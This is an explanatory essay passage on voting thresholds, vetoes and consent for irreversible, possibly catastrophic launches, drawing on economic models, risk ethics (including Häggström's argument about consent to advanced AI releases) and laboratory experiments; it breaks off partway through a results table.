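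These percentages depend heavily on how much support fluctuates. If it only moved between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely, the ideal threshold would be 52.6% at d = 0.9 and 54.1% at d = 0.99. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by about 52% to 48%, under simple majority rule. Moldovanu and Rosar use the referendum to motivate their model but don't estimate how far British opinion would have swung in later votes. The model therefore gives a reason to require more than half, but it can't be used to judge whether 52% was enough. Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014 also used simple majorities for votes on independence, whereas Montenegro in 2006 required 55%.

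### Launching because a launch is coming anyway

A worse problem can arise when a launch would make people worse off on average. Suppose support is 20% in half of all periods, 55% in four periods out of ten, and 80% in one out of ten. The average is 40%, so a launch would replace a steady 0.5 per period with an average of 0.4. With d = 0.99, avoiding that loss in every future period is worth 9.9. A launch can bring nobody more than an extra ½ today, so everyone should want to wait forever, including those it would suit today. (In general the planner should never launch if d is above 1/[2(1 − average support)], which is 0.83 here.)

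Yet the group may still launch if people expect a launch as soon as support next exceeds half. Support exceeds half in every second period on average, so voting to wait only delays the launch. The group can expect one period with 20% support before the next majority for launching, and not having launched is worth 0.3 in that period. After discounting, waiting is worth 0.29. Voters who would benefit from a launch today gain 0.5 from it, so they vote to launch, and they win when support is 55%. Because everyone reasons this way, the expectation of an early launch proves correct.

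The opposite expectation is just as stable. If voters expect that nobody will ever vote to launch, waiting is worth the full 9.9, so everyone votes to wait. The same voters, with the same interests and voting rule, can end up in either situation.

A two-thirds rule prevents the bad outcome in this example. A launch would then need a period with 80% support, which comes only once in ten votes, so waiting would delay it much longer. This makes waiting worth about 1.2, more than the ½ from launching today, so even voters who would benefit from a launch vote against it. A higher threshold can therefore change how people vote as well as how many votes a launch needs.

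Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. In the example, each voter loses 9.7 in the bad outcome under simple majority rule if d is 0.99 and 99.7 if d is 0.999, and the loss grows without limit as d approaches 1. When average support is above half and the group should launch at some point, the loss from too high a threshold stays below 1, where 1 is the difference a launch makes in a single period between someone it suits and someone it doesn't.

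This limit on the harm caution can do is open to some doubt. It depends on people voting for a launch that would hurt them today because they see that a high threshold would otherwise block something likely to benefit them later. If real voters aren't so far-sighted, a minority could hold up a good launch for a very long time. The case for a supermajority also weakens if the same people would gain from a launch in every period. Waiting then reveals nothing new, and Moldovanu and Rosar note that simple majority rule is best. Their argument for a supermajority further requires a polarised electorate, in which the middle voter feels more strongly about today's effects than the average voter does.

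### Letting both sides win for good

Nigel Farage, who led the UK Independence Party and campaigned to leave the EU, said before the referendum that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business", but that a two-thirds majority would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this idea into a rule under which the group launches if launching wins by a set margin, gives up launching for good if waiting wins by the same margin, and otherwise votes again.

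Suppose, in the example above, that either side needs 55% to win permanently. If people expected the group to launch whenever support allowed it, they would want to rule out launching for good at the first opportunity. They could do so in the half of all periods when support is 20%. Waiting today would then bring an even chance of permanent safety at the next vote, so it would be worth about 5. Nobody would give that up for ½, so the group would not launch as expected, which rules out the bad outcome. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that this works for any margin, as long as average support is below half and people care enough about the future.

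However, a decision never to launch has to be credible. A parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one decided, and a company that renounces a technology can't stop a competitor from developing it. If people doubt that waiting can become permanent, they are back in the original game, where only a high threshold for launching protects them.

### How a higher threshold can make voters less cautious

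Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that votes at most twice. In each of two periods, a project is worth 1 to some members and 0 to the others, less a cost that everyone shares. At the first vote, members know what the project is worth to them in that period but not in the next. If they approve it, it runs for both periods; otherwise, they vote again in the second.

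Take three voters who each have an even chance of benefiting in any period, and a project that costs each of them 0.15 per period. For someone who doesn't benefit today, launching now is worth −0.15 + 0.35 = 0.20. Waiting is worth 0.30 under simple majority rule, because the project will probably pass a later vote if this voter likes it by then. Waiting is worth only 0.11 under unanimity, because there is a one-in-eight chance that all three will like the project at the same time. So today's losers vote to wait under simple majority rule but to launch under unanimity, for fear of never getting another chance. If none of the three benefits today, the project therefore launches immediately only under the stricter rule.

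That is acceptable in this example, since the project should bring each voter 0.70 over the two periods. But a committee can't assume that a high threshold will make each member more careful. Members who think a launch is probably worthwhile, and expect opponents to block it later, have a reason to launch whenever they can.

A higher threshold can also have the more familiar effect of helping to prevent bad projects. Suppose the cost is 0.8 and the electorate is very large. Someone who benefits today expects to lose 0.10 over both periods if the project launches now. Under simple majority rule, waiting has an expected loss of 0.15, because the second vote has an even chance of passing the project and this person may no longer benefit by then. They therefore vote for a project that they expect to harm them, for much the same reason as the voters who launched because a launch was coming anyway.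 Under a two-thirds rule, a second vote would almost certainly fail, so they could safely wait.

Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6%) and two-thirds when results are averaged over good and bad projects and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Simple majority rule would be best without the second vote, but with it is the worst rule, behind even unanimity. If the chance of undoing the project afterwards is no more than one half, the best threshold in all but small groups is still between 7/11 and three-quarters.

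The option to wait can also make a group worse off. In a very large electorate, Messner and Polborn's formulas give an average payoff of 0.19 per voter if there is only one vote. Adding a second vote under a two-thirds rule leaves this unchanged, but adding one under simple majority rule cuts it to 0.10. In smaller groups with more than five members, the option to wait lowers the average payoff even under the best possible threshold. Most of the loss in large groups therefore comes from combining the option to wait with simple majority rule. These averages assume that a project can lower each voter's payoff by at most 1 per period, which is far less than a catastrophe would.

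### When only the risky option provides information

In those models a simple majority is often too eager to launch. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) reaches the opposite conclusion, that majorities try new things too little. The results differ because Strulovici's voters learn whether a reform suits them only by living under it, and they can go back to the old policy if a majority wants to.

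A small example shows why voters may be reluctant to try a reform. Suppose three people each get 1 from the existing policy. A reform would give 1.3 to anyone it suits and 0 to anyone else, and each person independently has a 40% chance of being suited. If they tried the reform, they would all learn immediately whether it suits them, and would then choose a policy permanently.

- One person deciding alone would try the reform, keep it if it suited them and otherwise go back. That is worth 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.12.
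- Under simple majority rule, trying the reform is worth only 0.98 to each person, so all three refuse to try it, even though the information would be free.
- If keeping the reform required unanimity, trying it would be worth 1.02, and they would go ahead.

Under majority rule, each of the three people fears what Strulovici calls the loser trap, in which the other two benefit from the reform and impose it on the third. Requiring unanimity removes that danger by giving each person a veto, but it creates winner frustration, in which the group drops the reform even if it suits two of the three very well. The best rule depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. In Strulovici's main model, every fixed voting threshold leads to too little experimentation, but a threshold that rises on a schedule announced in advance can give the ideal result. If the reform is good, more people should discover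 over time that it suits them, so the group can reasonably require more votes to continue it.

Both results arise because today's majority can't control tomorrow's. When launching is permanent and waiting keeps the question open, voters may launch early because they expect others to do so later. When a trial is temporary but could become permanent, they may refuse to start it. Strulovici's model fits fairly well when the group can call off a field trial, but it doesn't fit an irreversible launch, because no one can use what the launch reveals. His argument for more experimentation therefore has little force in that case.

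Strulovici also considers reforms whose drawbacks appear as sudden disasters, so each month without one is reassuring. A majority may then experiment for too short or too long a time. Voters who have not yet suffered a disaster grow more confident and keep experimenting, while a planner would also count the losses of those who have. This version looks closer to the problem of catastrophic risk, although its disasters strike people one at a time and leave the rest free to vote again.

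### Voters with different risk beliefs

These three voting models mostly vary what people stand to gain. Their voters start with the same odds but differ in whether the new policy suits them, whereas A and E want the same things and disagree about the danger by a factor of two hundred. The thresholds of 76% or two-thirds therefore should not be applied to a dispute about risk.

Some of the reasoning carries over. D puts the risk of a launch at 5% and expects to lose 4 if the launch goes ahead. If D thinks there is a 95% chance that next year's vote will approve a launch anyway, a successful vote to wait this year prevents, on average, only a twentieth of that loss, or 0.2. A side benefit of 0.3 from going first would then be enough for D to vote for a launch, even though D expects the launch to do about thirteen times as much harm as the benefit is worth.

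Evidence can change voters' beliefs in a way that it can't change their tastes. Suppose Ann puts the risk of catastrophe from a launch at 20%, Bob puts it at 80%, and both would launch if it were below 50%. They agree on a test that is right nine times in ten. A clean result would lower Bob's estimate to 31%, and a warning would raise Ann's to 69%, so either result would lead one of them to switch sides. Ann sees a 74% chance of a clean result, while Bob sees a 74% chance of a warning. Each is therefore fairly confident that the test will change the other's mind, and both are reasoning correctly from their initial estimates.

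*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen 2021) proves a general version of this. Neither person expects the evidence to move their own belief in a particular direction, since they would already have changed it if they did. But each expects the evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. Ann expects Bob's estimate to fall from 80% to an average of 48%, while Bob expects Ann's to rise from 20% to an average of 52%. When there are more than two possibilities, the theorem holds only under some conditions. The *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen 2020) gives an example in which the prediction about direction fails because the possible results can't be ranked from reassuring to alarming.

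This can make it easier for voters to agree on a test than on a decision. Suppose the original five voters can run a test that gives a warning 90% of the time if the launch would fail and 9% of the time if it would succeed. Their break-even probability is still 1%.

| Voter | Risk belief before | After a clean result | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.06% | 4.8% |
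| D | 5% | 0.6% | 34% |
| E | 20% | 2.7% | 71% |

A, B and E would vote the same way whatever the test showed, but C and D would follow the result. After a clean result the group launches by four to one, and after a warning it waits by three to two. Without the test, a simple majority would launch straight away, so by E's estimate the test cuts the expected loss from 19 to about 1.3. If the rule were unanimity and the group were going to wait anyway, a test could not help E and might increase the pressure on E to give in. A pessimist's attitude to testing therefore depends on what the group would do without a test. A and B would see the test as a small waste of time, because they are almost sure how it will turn out.

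Millner, Ollivier and Simon (2014), in *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs*, apply this kind of learning to elections. Two parties want the same things for voters but disagree about what a policy will do. The party in power chooses a policy, which may reveal who is right, and then faces an election. If it does, both parties agree on what to do next and the election hardly matters. If it doesn't, the governing party may lose and have to live with a policy it thinks is wrong.

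That gives every governing party an extra reason to experiment, whatever it believes. Suppose a party values the next period at 10 if the truth is known, at 8 if the truth is unknown but it stays in charge, and at 5 if the truth is unknown and it has to compete. A policy that raises the chance of learning the truth by 40 percentage points then has an informational benefit of 0.8 for a party sure of staying in power and 2.0 for one that faces an election. Millner and colleagues conclude that parties facing elections experiment more than they would if secure in office, whereas Strulovici's voters experiment less than they should. The results differ because his voters fear losing control to people whose interests evidence can't change, while the parties expect evidence to change their opponents' beliefs.

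Millner and colleagues do not analyze irreversibility, but one of their examples shows why it matters. Higher emissions make it easier to learn how the climate responds to them, so a government might set a looser limit than it would otherwise prefer to settle the disagreement. The extra emissions would then cause some of the damage the government is trying to measure. Optimists who are certain that a successful launch would silence their critics have the same incentive, but if the launch causes a catastrophe, there may be no later election in which they can admit their mistake.

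All of this assumes that people agree on what the evidence would mean, as Ann and Bob did when they both accepted that the test was right nine times in ten. Millner and colleagues cite work showing that people who are unsure how reliable the evidence is may keep disagreeing no matter how much of it they see, even if they all update rationally. If E still expects the danger to appear only at full scale, a small trial that finds no danger will leave E's estimate at 20%, however sure A was that it would change E's mind. Before running a test, the group could ask each member to write down what they would believe after each possible result. If E writes 20% in every case, the voters disagree about the test as well as the risk, and they may be able to design a better test.

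## Arguments and models: vetoes and consent for those at risk

Suppose no test can settle the dispute, and the group launches by three votes to two. E now faces what E estimates to be a one-in-five chance of catastrophe from a launch E voted against. E could accept that majorities are usually right and still complain that A, B and C had no right to take this risk with someone else's life. If the complaint is sound, people in E's position may be entitled to a veto, even if vetoes make the group slower and less accurate.

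### Risk imposed without consent

Medicine already gives the person at risk a veto, since a patient can refuse whatever the doctor recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this with democracy, which people often defend by citing Condorcet's jury theorem and the wisdom of large numbers, whereas a patient is a single non-expert.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi driver who approaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to release the AI model GPT-5 but had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

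It is hard to turn this complaint into a general right. Robert Nozick asked in 1974, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, how small a chance of harming someone has to be before it no longer violates their rights. If every chance counts, almost everything is forbidden, including making toast, which carries perhaps a one-in-billions risk of killing a neighbour. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the more plausible view that only some risks require consent, but then somebody has to decide which ones. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the trouble lies in the idea of risk, and that people can ask how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. That may help with toast, but it helps less with a first launch because there are no earlier launches to show what is normal.

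Disagreement makes the line harder to draw, because A's estimate of 0.1% and E's of 20% could fall on opposite sides of it. E may have no complaint if A's estimate is used, but using E's own would give anyone who thinks the risk is high enough a right to stop everyone else.

Contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, face the same difficulty. They compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up gains and losses, so a small benefit to millions can't outweigh one person's death. Many of them discount a harm by its probability when judging how strong a complaint is. The launch has an expected value to E of 0.9 by A's beliefs, which gives E no complaint, but −19 by E's own beliefs. A contractualist could reply that E's complaint counts if E's risk belief is reasonable, but the group would then have to decide which risk beliefs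 are reasonable before it knew who had a veto.

A layperson's refusal can be reasonable even when experts say the risk is tiny. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes someone who checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. He can still sensibly refuse to let somebody point it at his head and pull the trigger. Hansson argues that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. Suppose experts put the risk of a launch at 0.01%, but a citizen thinks there is a 5% chance that the experts' whole approach is mistaken, in which case the risk would be 10%. The citizen should then put the overall risk at about 0.5%, nearly all of it from possible expert error.

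The all-affected principle is weaker than a right to refuse. It says that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine three actors who can carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three seems unfair, and it may also be a poor guide to whether the project is harmful, because people who thought it dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out. But the principle gives people only a say, not a veto, and E lost despite having a say.

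### The price of unanimity

The best-known economic argument for going further comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask what voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a whole class of decisions. That person weighs two kinds of cost. External costs are what the person expects to lose when others decide against their wishes. They fall as a decision needs more approvals, and reach zero when it needs everybody's. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more approvals are needed, and rise steeply near unanimity because the group can no longer replace a member who demands too much. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to whoever is most stubborn and seems most unreasonable.

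A group of ten can illustrate how the best rule depends on the stakes. Suppose that when a decision needs k approvals, decision-making costs are 10/(11 − k), and external costs are a fixed amount of damage for each member whose approval is not needed.

| Damage per member whose approval is not needed | Total cost, 6 of 10 | Total cost, 8 of 10 | Total cost, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10 |
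| 1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 42 | 23 | 10 |

The least burdensome rule is six of ten in the first row, eight in the second and all ten in the third. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that people will not accept a rule far short of unanimity for collective decisions that could severely damage them, such as by taking their property. Their example is a zoning board that needs nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets an owner change how a plot is used. A catastrophe would do more harm than a change to a neighbouring plot, so the argument seems to favour a veto for E.

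A veto with side payments works if members are honest. In the five-voter example, the launch has an expected value of 2.3 to A, B and C together and an expected loss of 23 to D and E, so no side payment could get everyone to agree, and the group waits. But a veto also rewards members for exaggerating the risk, because nobody can check what they believe. Suppose all five put the risk at 0.1%, so that the launch is worth 0.9 to each. E could pretend to be terrified and demand up to 3.6 from the other four in exchange for consent.

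Buchanan's answer was to require unanimity only for the rules. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he thought people would agree unanimously to a constitution that let them make most later decisions with less than unanimous support. When agreeing to such a constitution, E might well accept majority rule for taxes and roads but refuse it for anything that could kill everyone.

Unanimity is also ambiguous. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes a rule under which any group of people who agree may go ahead together from one under which the whole political community must authorise every action. The first rule suits mountaineers, who mostly endanger themselves. Applied to a launch, it would let A, B and C go ahead because they agree with one another.

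### A veto for each person

Häggström at first finds it plausible that nobody may risk his life without his informed consent. He then considers Hansson's objection that giving each affected person a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, and would stop the technological progress that made societies rich. In Hansson's view, anything less than a veto for each person should not be called informed consent, because some individuals could not opt out.

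A simple calculation supports Hansson's objection. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a harmless project, all the people in a country of ten million will consent to only about one such project in 22,000. Hansson also objects that nobody can draw up a precise list of the people a large project affects, and that asking for consent only lets them accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have helped shape it. Some countries have let towns refuse a nuclear waste site, but a town's residents are easy to list and the waste can go somewhere else.

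Hansson's objection is strongest against a veto over everything. Very few projects could kill everyone, so a veto limited to those wouldn't block bridges or railways. But deciding which projects qualify is hard. For almost any new technology, someone among eight billion people will sincerely believe it could end the world, so individuals can't be left to decide when their own veto applies. A public body would have to decide, by a rule that doesn't require unanimity, and E might lose that vote too.

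### Collective consent

Häggström falls back on requiring democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. Even if advanced AI causes no catastrophe, he expects it to upend the labour market and transform every part of society, so he thinks going ahead without clear democratic approval would be unjust. Such approval would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Some current proposals for governing AI would require public consent in some form.

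A collective decision of this kind addresses the complaint of people who say nobody asked them. But it does not amount to E's consent, as Häggström recognises when he abandons the medical model. It also raises the problem of who belongs to the collective.

Children are about 30% of the world's population and have the most years to lose, or to gain if a successful launch lengthens lives. Parents consent to medical treatment on a child's behalf, and a few writers have suggested, for the same reason, giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. This would shift influence towards parents, but a parent who thinks the risk is 0.1% would use that estimate when casting the child's vote too.

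Future people can't vote, and if the launch kills everyone they will never exist. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which is more than a million for each person now alive. If their representatives had votes in proportion, nobody else's vote would matter. Reserving a small share of votes for them, or appointing an official who can delay a launch, seems more workable. Such an official would probably favour waiting over both launching and renouncing the technology, since a fifty-year delay would matter very little to people who may live thousands of years from now. Häggström has come to think that appealing to future generations is impractical and unnecessary, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

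Foreigners can't vote in the country that launches. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even if every American approved, 96% of those at risk would have had no say. A vote among governments would include more of them, but it would have to give Tuvalu either the same weight as India or almost none. It might also fail to bind the country that mattered. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a project that would change the whole world's climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Excluding it seems fair, since it has given up nothing, but the vote then restrains only the four that agreed to abide by it.

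Voters also have to specify what their consent covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half. An electorate that approved each release separately could therefore accept a total risk that hardly any voter would have approved.

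### When one person can act, and when one person can block

Vetoes look less attractive when a group's members share the same goal and are unsure only of the facts. Bostrom and colleagues study groups like this in which any member can act alone. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who could take a harmful step, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake it for a good one. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

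If each of N people wrongly approves a harmful launch with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

chance that at least one launches = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If any of ten people can launch alone, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging the launch, a bad launch has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of going ahead. If each of them instead has a veto, a good launch has the same chance of being blocked. With a veto for each of the UN's 193 members and the same error rate, only about one good launch in 20,000 would go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues describe the two cases as formally the same with the sign reversed, and suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be mistakes of this kind. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the point about online forums, where a reviewer who can suppress a post may be as mistaken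 as an author who insists on publishing it.

Intermediate rules do far better:

| Approvals needed from ten people | Harmful launch goes ahead | Good launch blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may launch) | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 6 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 620 million | 1.2% |
| 10 (anyone may veto) | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

The two 40% figures are for different mistakes, and a wrong launch is worse than a wrong refusal. Suppose a wrong launch loses 99, a wrong refusal forgoes 1, and harmful and good launches are equally common. The expected loss is then about 20 when anyone may launch, 0.2 when anyone may veto, and less than 0.0002 when six approvals are needed. So even when a wrong launch is this much worse, a veto protects against honest mistakes far less well than requiring six approvals, provided the mistakes are independent.

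The symmetry also disappears when the decision is repeated. Suppose the ten reconsider every year, and each year's mistakes are independent of earlier ones. If anyone may launch, there is a 79% chance of a harmful launch within three years, because one mistake is enough. If anyone may veto, there is a 6% chance that a good launch is still blocked after three years, because someone has to veto it by mistake every year. Real objectors often repeat the same mistake, so vetoes probably last longer in practice, but a later decision can still lift them.

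Members can correct for the curse themselves. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted, and require a more favourable estimate than they would if nobody else could act. In one version of the model, the estimate has to exceed zero by half a typical error when two people can act, and by a full typical error when four can. A lone objector should similarly ask what the other nine know. Failing that, the group can adopt any rule that gives the decision to one person or to a majority. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the curse. In the example, this would cut the chance of error from 40% to 5%.

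All this assumes that the voters share a goal. The original five do, so E's case for a veto is weaker than it first appears. It would be much stronger if A, B and C owned shares in the launch and E did not, because E's refusal might then not be a mistake.

### What a veto protects

A veto can block any change, including one that would make people safer. Buchanan and Tullock themselves point out in *The Rule of Unanimity* that people also lose out when they fail to take a useful joint step.

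Suppose a rival country will launch no matter what the five voters do, but the voters can each pay 1 for a safeguard that guarantees success. Since success is worth 1 and failure −99, the safeguard is worth 100 times the probability of failure to each voter, using that voter's own estimate.

| Voter | Value of the safeguard | Value less cost | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.9 | refuse |
| B | 0.1 | −0.9 | refuse |
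| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | refuse |
| D | 5 | 4 | accept |
| E | 20 | 19 | accept |

These are the expected utilities from the original vote with their signs reversed. Under a unanimity rule, D and E could have stopped a launch by their own group, but here the same rule lets A block the safeguard. D and E could solve the problem by paying the other three a total of 2.3, if payments are possible.

Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2018), in *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, model the same situation in a whole economy. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how often economic disasters strike, and each group holds half the political power. A policy to reduce the danger needs both groups' approval. Baker and colleagues measure willingness to pay as the highest permanent tax on consumption that both would accept, and compare it with willingness to pay in a similar economy where everyone agrees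 about the risk. They chose the model's numbers to fit American financial data and the spread of professional growth forecasts.

| Case | Highest acceptable tax | Fall compared with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the risk | 55.3% to 55.7% | |
| Disagreement, policy makes disasters harmless | 46.1% | 17% |
| Disagreement, policy prevents disasters | 38.1% | 32% |
| The same, with no payments between the groups | 33.8% | about 40% |

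The 17% comes from private insurance. Pessimists have already bought cover from optimists, who think they are selling it at a good price, so there is less need for a public remedy.

A policy that prevents disasters altogether also puts an end to betting on them. Each group believes it is winning these bets and wants compensation for losing them, which takes off another 15 percentage points. (If disasters still happen but do no harm, as when a seawall holds back a rising sea, the bets can continue.)

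The last 8 points are political. When one group can't pay the other for its support, the less willing group sets the limit, which in this model is generally the optimists.

Only those 8 points measure the veto's own effect. When payments are possible, requiring both groups' approval lowers the acceptable tax by about 0.2 percentage points below what a planner would accept on everyone's behalf. Citing the 40% as the effect of giving optimists a veto would therefore be wrong.

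Disasters in the model destroy output but leave people alive, so optimists can pay insurance claims and pessimists can collect them. Insurance against extinction is worthless because no one survives to pay or be paid. A pessimist can still profit from the disagreement by borrowing from an optimist and promising to repay double if the world still exists in ten years, but the loan doesn't make the pessimist any safer. For extinction, the whole insurance effect and probably much of the betting effect would disappear, while the political effect would remain. Losing the first two should make people more willing to pay for prevention.

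In the model, support for prevention rises after a disaster, even though nobody learns anything from it. The disaster moves wealth from optimists to pessimists, who care more about preventing the next one. Baker and colleagues conclude that societies may adopt costly safeguards only after a disaster, which is too late if the first one kills everyone.

A veto also doesn't always protect people from agreeing to something harmful. In another of their experiments, a policy makes small disasters more frequent. Optimists think the frequency will rise by a tenth, and pessimists think it will quadruple. In most cases, both groups would give up more than 10% of their consumption for the policy because it gives them something to bet on. Either group could block the policy, but neither would object. This is another case of spurious unanimity, which a rule that relies on objections can't prevent.

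### Between a majority and a veto

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a compromise that gives every group of voters blocking power in proportion to its size. A quarter of the voters, if they agree, can rule out roughly the quarter of the options they like least. Moulin proved that this is the most blocking power a rule can give every group without sometimes ruling out every option.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt the idea to collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and also says which of them are acceptable. The rule then returns the options that society consents to, which may be all of them or none, and leaves the final choice among them to a later decision. Dong and colleagues give three grounds for withholding consent from an option:

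- Too few people find it acceptable.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a united minority.
- A decisively better option is available, in particular one that everybody accepts.

For the protection of minorities, their basic rule says that a coalition S, out of n voters, blocks an option c if no one in S finds c acceptable and

share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n,

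where |S| is the number of people in the coalition. The larger the coalition, the easier this is to satisfy.

Suppose the five voters have four options: launch now, launch after a trial, wait a year, or give up the technology. A, B and C accept launching now. D and E don't, and both rank it last, so they prefer three-quarters of the options to it. A coalition of two in five can block an option if its members prefer more than 60% of the options to it, so D and E together block launching now. E alone could not block it, because a single voter would have to prefer more than 80% of the options to it.

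The basic rule has a serious defect: it can eliminate every option except one that no voter accepts. Suppose there are three voters and four options. Each voter ranks a different one of the first three options last, ranks the fourth second to last, and finds only the other two acceptable. Each can block their last choice, because they prefer 75% of the options to it, which is more than the two-thirds required. This eliminates the first three options, even though two of the three voters accept each of them, and leaves only the fourth.

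Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a variant in which blocking power also depends on how many people accept the option. The coalition blocks c if none of its members accepts it and

|S| / (number of voters who accept c) > 1 − share of options that everyone in S prefers to c.

Any option that fewer than half the voters accept is blocked automatically. With A, B and C accepting an immediate launch, E can now block it alone, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. If D also accepted it, E's figure would drop to 1/4, which is not enough. A lone objector can therefore block a controversial launch, but not one that everyone else accepts.

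Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets: 319 cases in which people ranked AI answers to ethical questions, 600 artificial elections, nine surveys about political elections, 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive a kidney, and 60 built from judgements about how self-driving cars should behave. Simple majority approval let through options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The basic minority rule let through at least one option without majority support in all nine political surveys and all the kidney and self-driving car cases. In the typical political survey, 4% of voters accepted the least popular option it let through.

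The recommended variant made neither mistake, as Dong and colleagues had already proved it must. The tests are useful because they show how often the simpler rules fail on realistic opinions. However, none of the five collections involves an irreversible step. The tests also assume that people answered honestly, and they can't show whether the decisions would have turned out well.

### When there are only two options

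Proportional vetoes reduce to simple voting thresholds when the only options are to launch or to wait. People who prefer waiting prefer half the options to launching, so under the basic rule they need more than half the voters to block a launch. This is majority rule, and D and E lose. Under the recommended variant, if everyone outside the coalition accepts the launch, opponents can block it when they outnumber half its supporters. They therefore need more than a third of all voters, which amounts to requiring a two-thirds majority to launch. D and E can block the launch with two votes in five, but E alone cannot.

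Under the basic rule, D and E could block the launch when there were four options but can't when there are two, even though their opinion of launching hasn't changed. Their power to block it therefore depends on who writes the list of options. If a developer listed ten slightly different versions of the launch alongside waiting, D and E could block only the four versions they liked least under this rule, and six would remain.

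More surprisingly, the third ground for withholding consent gives every person a veto when a society can comfortably wait, and Hansson thought such a veto unworkable. Suppose A, B and C would rather launch but find waiting acceptable, as people often do when nothing urgent depends on the launch. Everyone then accepts waiting, so if even one voter, such as E, does not accept launching, waiting counts as decisively better and the launch loses consent. This gives A a reason to declare waiting unacceptable, whether or not A believes it.

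## Laboratory experiments on group decisions under risk

Several voting models assume that people reason in ways that do not come naturally. The strategic-voting argument against unanimity, for example, assumes that voters work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Economists have tested the models' predictions by paying people, mostly students, to make group decisions in a laboratory. Many of the predictions hold up fairly well, but people sometimes depart from them enough to change which voting rule works best.

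### Juries, unanimity and vetoes

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people act as juries. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the people whose own evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as the strategic-voting argument predicts. Groups using majority rule made better decisions than those requiring unanimity, but most of the difference disappeared when members could hold a straw poll first. Real committees normally talk before they vote, so much of the case against unanimity does not apply to them, at least when their members want the same thing.

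Unanimity also forces a voter with a mild doubt to either approve or block. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared unanimity with a rule that offers a third choice. In the experiment, 864 students in Bonn played 50 rounds in groups of nine. In each round, a computer secretly picked a red or a blue jar and showed each member one ball from it. Everyone earned 100 points if the group named the right jar and 10 if it did not. Five rounds counted for pay, and in each of these a correct decision earned each member €2.25 more than a wrong one.

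Red was the default, so choosing blue corresponds to launching. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine members voted for it. Under majority rule with a veto, members could vote for blue, vote for red or veto blue, and the group chose blue only if it won a majority and nobody vetoed it. A member who saw a red ball could therefore vote against blue without blocking it.

In half the sessions, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour, so a red ball was only a weak warning. In the others, red balls made up 30% of the red jar and 1% of the blue one. One red ball then favours the red jar by 30 to 1, while eight blue balls together favour the blue jar by only 16 to 1, so the group should choose red if even one member sees a red ball. Over the last 25 rounds, groups made the following shares of wrong decisions, with the theoretical predictions in brackets:

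| Rule | Weak warnings | Strong warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |
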